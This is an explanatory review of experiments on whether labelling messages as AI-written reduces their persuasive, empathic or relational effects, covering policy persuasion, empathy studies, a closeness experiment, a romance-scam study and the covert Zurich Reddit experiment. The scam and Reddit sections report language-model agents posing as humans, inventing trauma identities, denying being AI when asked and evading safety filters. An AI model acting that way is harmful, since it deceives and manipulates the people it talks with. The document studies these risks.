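In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They labeled the message as written by "an expert AI model" or "a policy expert", or left it unlabeled. About 92% of those who saw a label believed the label.

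The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Messages with the AI label were 1.0 point less persuasive than those with the human label, but the difference was not significant, and the estimate ranged from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 0.8. Passing as a human expert is therefore unlikely to have added more than about 3 points. That would still be almost a third of the messages' effect, so the data don't fully support the paper's title.

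Among people who believed the label, the gap grew to 1.8 points (p = 0.063). This comparison is less reliable because the researchers dropped about twice as many people from the human-label group as from the AI-label group, so the remaining groups may have differed in other ways. Older participants did respond less to the AI label than to the human one. The AI label made almost no difference (0.1 points) compared with no label, which is the more relevant comparison for a law that requires AI labels.

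The result was similar in live conversations. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o talk with 955 people and argue against a conspiracy theory or other poorly supported belief that each of them held. They told some people that the model was an AI and others that it was an "expert", and also varied whether it wrote in a humanlike style. Confidence in the belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other beliefs. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference.

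The "expert" label was a weak way to make people think they were talking to a human, because it never said so. In their closing comments, 45% of the people who saw it clearly described a human partner, while 21% suspected an AI. If the label changed the beliefs of only about half the people who saw it, the experiment would have missed much of any real effect.

Some results do suggest that a system has more influence when people take it for a human. Boissin and colleagues cite a working paper by N. Goel and colleagues, *Artificial Influence* (2025), in which AI-written corrections of false claims were more persuasive when attributed to a human expert. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes experiments by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label weakened health corrections, though less so when the arguments were strong. It also describes a study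 by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Participants' belief in the theories fell more when they thought the model was human. If participants guessed for themselves whether it was human, the comparison has the same flaw as the one in the debate experiment.

Labels affect how much people believe headlines and images. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found in experiments with 4,976 people that the label lowered a headline's perceived accuracy, whether the headline was true or false and whether a human or an AI wrote it. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, warning labels on AI-made images reduced belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. One likely reason is that a photograph is evidence only if a camera took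 it, and a headline, unlike a policy argument that readers can judge partly on its content, gives them no argument to weigh, so they have to rely on the source.

### Feeling heard

Labels have a more consistent effect on emotional support. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people received AI-written replies to their own emotional experiences. People rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when the researchers said a human had written them.

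In the first study, participants described a recent experience, waited a minute and read a reply labeled as written by either an AI or another participant. They rated the reply's empathy 0.34 standard deviations higher when it had the human label. A random person who saw the human label would rate it higher than a random person who saw the AI label about 60% of the time. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, repeated the study as a class project with 272 people and a newer model, and found a gap of 0.47 standard deviations.

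The label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling or care. In Zhao's data, it had a smaller and non-significant effect on how well people felt the writer understood them. That makes sense, because people can accept that a machine has understood their problem without believing that it feels anything about it.

People can respond well to a model's writing but less well when they think an AI wrote it. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) separated the effect of who wrote a message from the effect of who people thought wrote it. AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones did, but people felt less heard when they thought a message came from an AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) notes that these effects cancelled out when the labels were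 accurate, so the AI had an advantage over humans only when people didn't know it was an AI.

### Feeling close to a stranger

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) used the full four-group design with 334 German students. Each student answered eight personal questions, such as what they valued most in a friendship, and read a partner's answers after giving their own. The exchange seemed live, but the researchers had collected the partners' answers in advance from six real people and six fictional students generated with Google's PaLM 2. Students then rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles with increasing overlap.

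The table shows the average ratings. The figures in the last column are calculated from the published averages for larger groups.

| Who wrote the answers | Label: "a person" | Label: "an AI" |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 3.85 | About 3.7 |
| PaLM 2 | 4.48 | About 3.7 |

Across both sources, students felt closer to a partner labelled human (4.17) than to one labelled AI (3.72). The paper's full title says that the AI outperformed humans "only when labelled as human". The table fits that description, but the interaction between source and label is not significant (p = 0.155). The effect of the human label could have been anywhere from slightly smaller for the model than for the people to about 1.4 points larger.

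For PaLM 2's answers alone, the gap between the two labels is about 0.7 points, or about 2.6 times its standard error, so passing as a person probably helped the model's characters. Students who thought their partner was an AI also wrote slightly shorter answers (182 words on average, against 198), which suggests they put less effort into the exchange. But even they felt closer to their partner at the end than at the start.

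The researchers had also planned to measure trust with a game in which students could send their partner real money. Nearly half of the students sent the maximum, so the researchers dropped this measure. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether feeling closer changed what anyone did.

### Where the label matters

The table compares the effects in standard deviations. The medical advice figures come from 1,050 people in the first study in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*. That study attributed the same text to different authors. The policy and closeness figures are calculated from the published results.

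| Outcome | Study | Effect of an AI label instead of a human one |
|---|---|---|
| Change in policy opinion | Gallegos and colleagues | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Closeness to a stranger | Kleinert and colleagues | −0.24 |
| Empathy of medical advice | *Influence of believed AI involvement* | −0.27 |
| Reliability of medical advice | *Influence of believed AI involvement* | −0.28 |
| Empathy of a personal reply | Rubin and colleagues, first study | −0.34 |
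| Empathy of a personal reply | Zhao | −0.47 |

The label's effect on policy opinions plausibly lies between −0.18 and 0.05, so it is probably smaller than the label's effect on empathy. The label seems to matter more when people judge the sender or the relationship than when they weigh an argument.

However, only the policy experiment recorded a change in what people believed about the world, while the others recorded how people rated a message or a partner. People may rate an AI as less empathetic because they think machines can't feel, and still do what it suggests. None of these experiments measured whether the extra closeness or empathy made people more willing to act.

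These experiments probably also miss one way that passing as human helps, because participants had to read the message or finish the exchange. Outside an experiment, people can ignore a message. Participants in Rubin and colleagues' studies consistently chose a human when they wanted emotional engagement, and *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes the same preference. A system honestly labeled as AI could therefore lose much of its audience, even if the people who stayed were just as easy to influence.

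### Romance scams

In some schemes, victims act partly because they wrongly believe they are talking to a human. In a romance-baiting scam, for example, someone builds a friendship or romance by text over weeks, then steers the victim towards a fake investment.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested whether a model could do the trust-building part. For a week, 22 volunteers chatted over WhatsApp with two partners, a trained member of staff and an agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The volunteers thought the study was about online relationships and did not know that an AI was involved. The agent had a life story and an instruction not to reveal that it was an AI. Other software split its messages into short bursts, added typos and delays, and restarted the chat after long silences.

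On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The model succeeded with 46% of volunteers (about ten people) and the human partners with 18% (about four). Volunteers also reported more trust in the model than in the human partners (p = 0.007).

The sample is very small. The difference would be significant (p = 0.03) if everyone who did what the human partner asked also did what the model asked, but not if no one did what both asked (p = 0.18). The model also recommended a productivity app, while the human partners recommended a puzzle app. The human partners did the job as part of their normal work, and volunteers sent them far fewer messages than they sent the model. More volunteers may have done what the model asked because it was always available and always showed interest.

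No group knew from the start that one partner was an AI, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model gained by passing. But passing clearly kept the deception going. One volunteer became suspicious and asked whether the partner was using AI to answer, but believed the partner's reply that he was typing between work projects. The students in the closeness experiment warmed even to a partner labelled as an AI, so disclosure might not have prevented all trust.

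The people who run these scams may care more about cost than persuasion. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and estimate that 87% of the workforce, many of them trafficked, handle the early text conversations. A model that passes could replace those workers and reach more victims, even if it were no more persuasive. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said ChatGPT was part of their daily work, mostly for translating, polishing and drafting messages. They described no fully automated scams and said forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the models.

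### False peers and the Reddit experiment

A false crowd works in a similar way. Suppose 40 people comment on a proposal and 10 of them support it. If someone adds 60 supportive comments from automated accounts, support appears to rise from 25% to 70%. The added comments don't need good arguments, because readers treat each one as another person's opinion. If the comments were labeled as automated, readers would learn almost nothing from them about what other people think.

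Another example is false personal experience, which was central to a covert experiment by University of Zurich researchers. Between late 2024 and early 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions and award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. The accounts posed as ordinary users, and some claimed identities that gave their arguments extra weight, such as a survivor of sexual assault or a trauma counsellor. In their draft, the researchers reported that these comments earned deltas several times as often as human users' comments.

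No group of readers saw the same comments with an AI label, so the experiment can't show whether the comments worked because of their arguments, their invented life stories or the belief that a person had written them. The comparison with human users is also weak, because those users chose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in. Deltas are a public sign that someone has changed their mind, but they don't show how long the change lasted.

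The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and filed a complaint with the university. They objected mainly that the researchers had experimented on people without consent, in a forum that banned undisclosed AI comments. Critics also objected to the invented trauma and to the use of personal details inferred from users' posting histories. After the outcry, the researchers decided not to publish. Gressel and colleagues also deceived their participants, but those people had volunteered for a study, had an ethics board's protection, and learned the truth at the end, when they could have their data deleted.

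### Two views of what passing tells us

People who see passing as a danger can point to harms that depend on it. A romance scam, a fake crowd and a made-up survivor's story are all much less effective if people know that a machine is writing. Jones and Bergen warn about "counterfeit people" and say that models able to pose as humans could help to spread misinformation or trick people into giving things away. Models that everyone recognised immediately could not run such schemes without human help.

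Even for these harms, a Turing test measures only part of what a system needs. The scam agent had to remember a week of conversation, start chats itself and choose when to make its request. But it didn't need to survive determined questioning. It sometimes forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, and excuses such as being forgetful were enough to cover these mistakes. So a system with a modest pass rate could still be capable of a scam.

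There is also good evidence that passing a Turing test is a weak guide to persuasiveness. In the experiments on policy messages and conspiracy beliefs, labelling the source as human had little or no detectable effect on persuasion. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its win rate in a Turing test but did not improve its arguments. GPT-5 persuaded most of the people it advised, even though nearly all of them recognised it as an AI. Pass rates would therefore be a poor predictor of which models can change people's opinions most.

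These positions are compatible, because one is about what certain deceptions require and the other is about how well pass rates predict persuasion in general. Together they suggest a limit to what AI labels can achieve. Labels seem to do little to make factual arguments less persuasive. They could do more against systems that pose as friends or as crowds of people, but the people running those schemes have a strong incentive to leave the labels off.

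In Gressel and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 never disclosed that they were AIs when given the scam agent's instructions, although the researchers put five direct questions to each model 20 times. Three commercial safety filters identified none of 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations as scams, because the messages looked like ordinary friendly chat.
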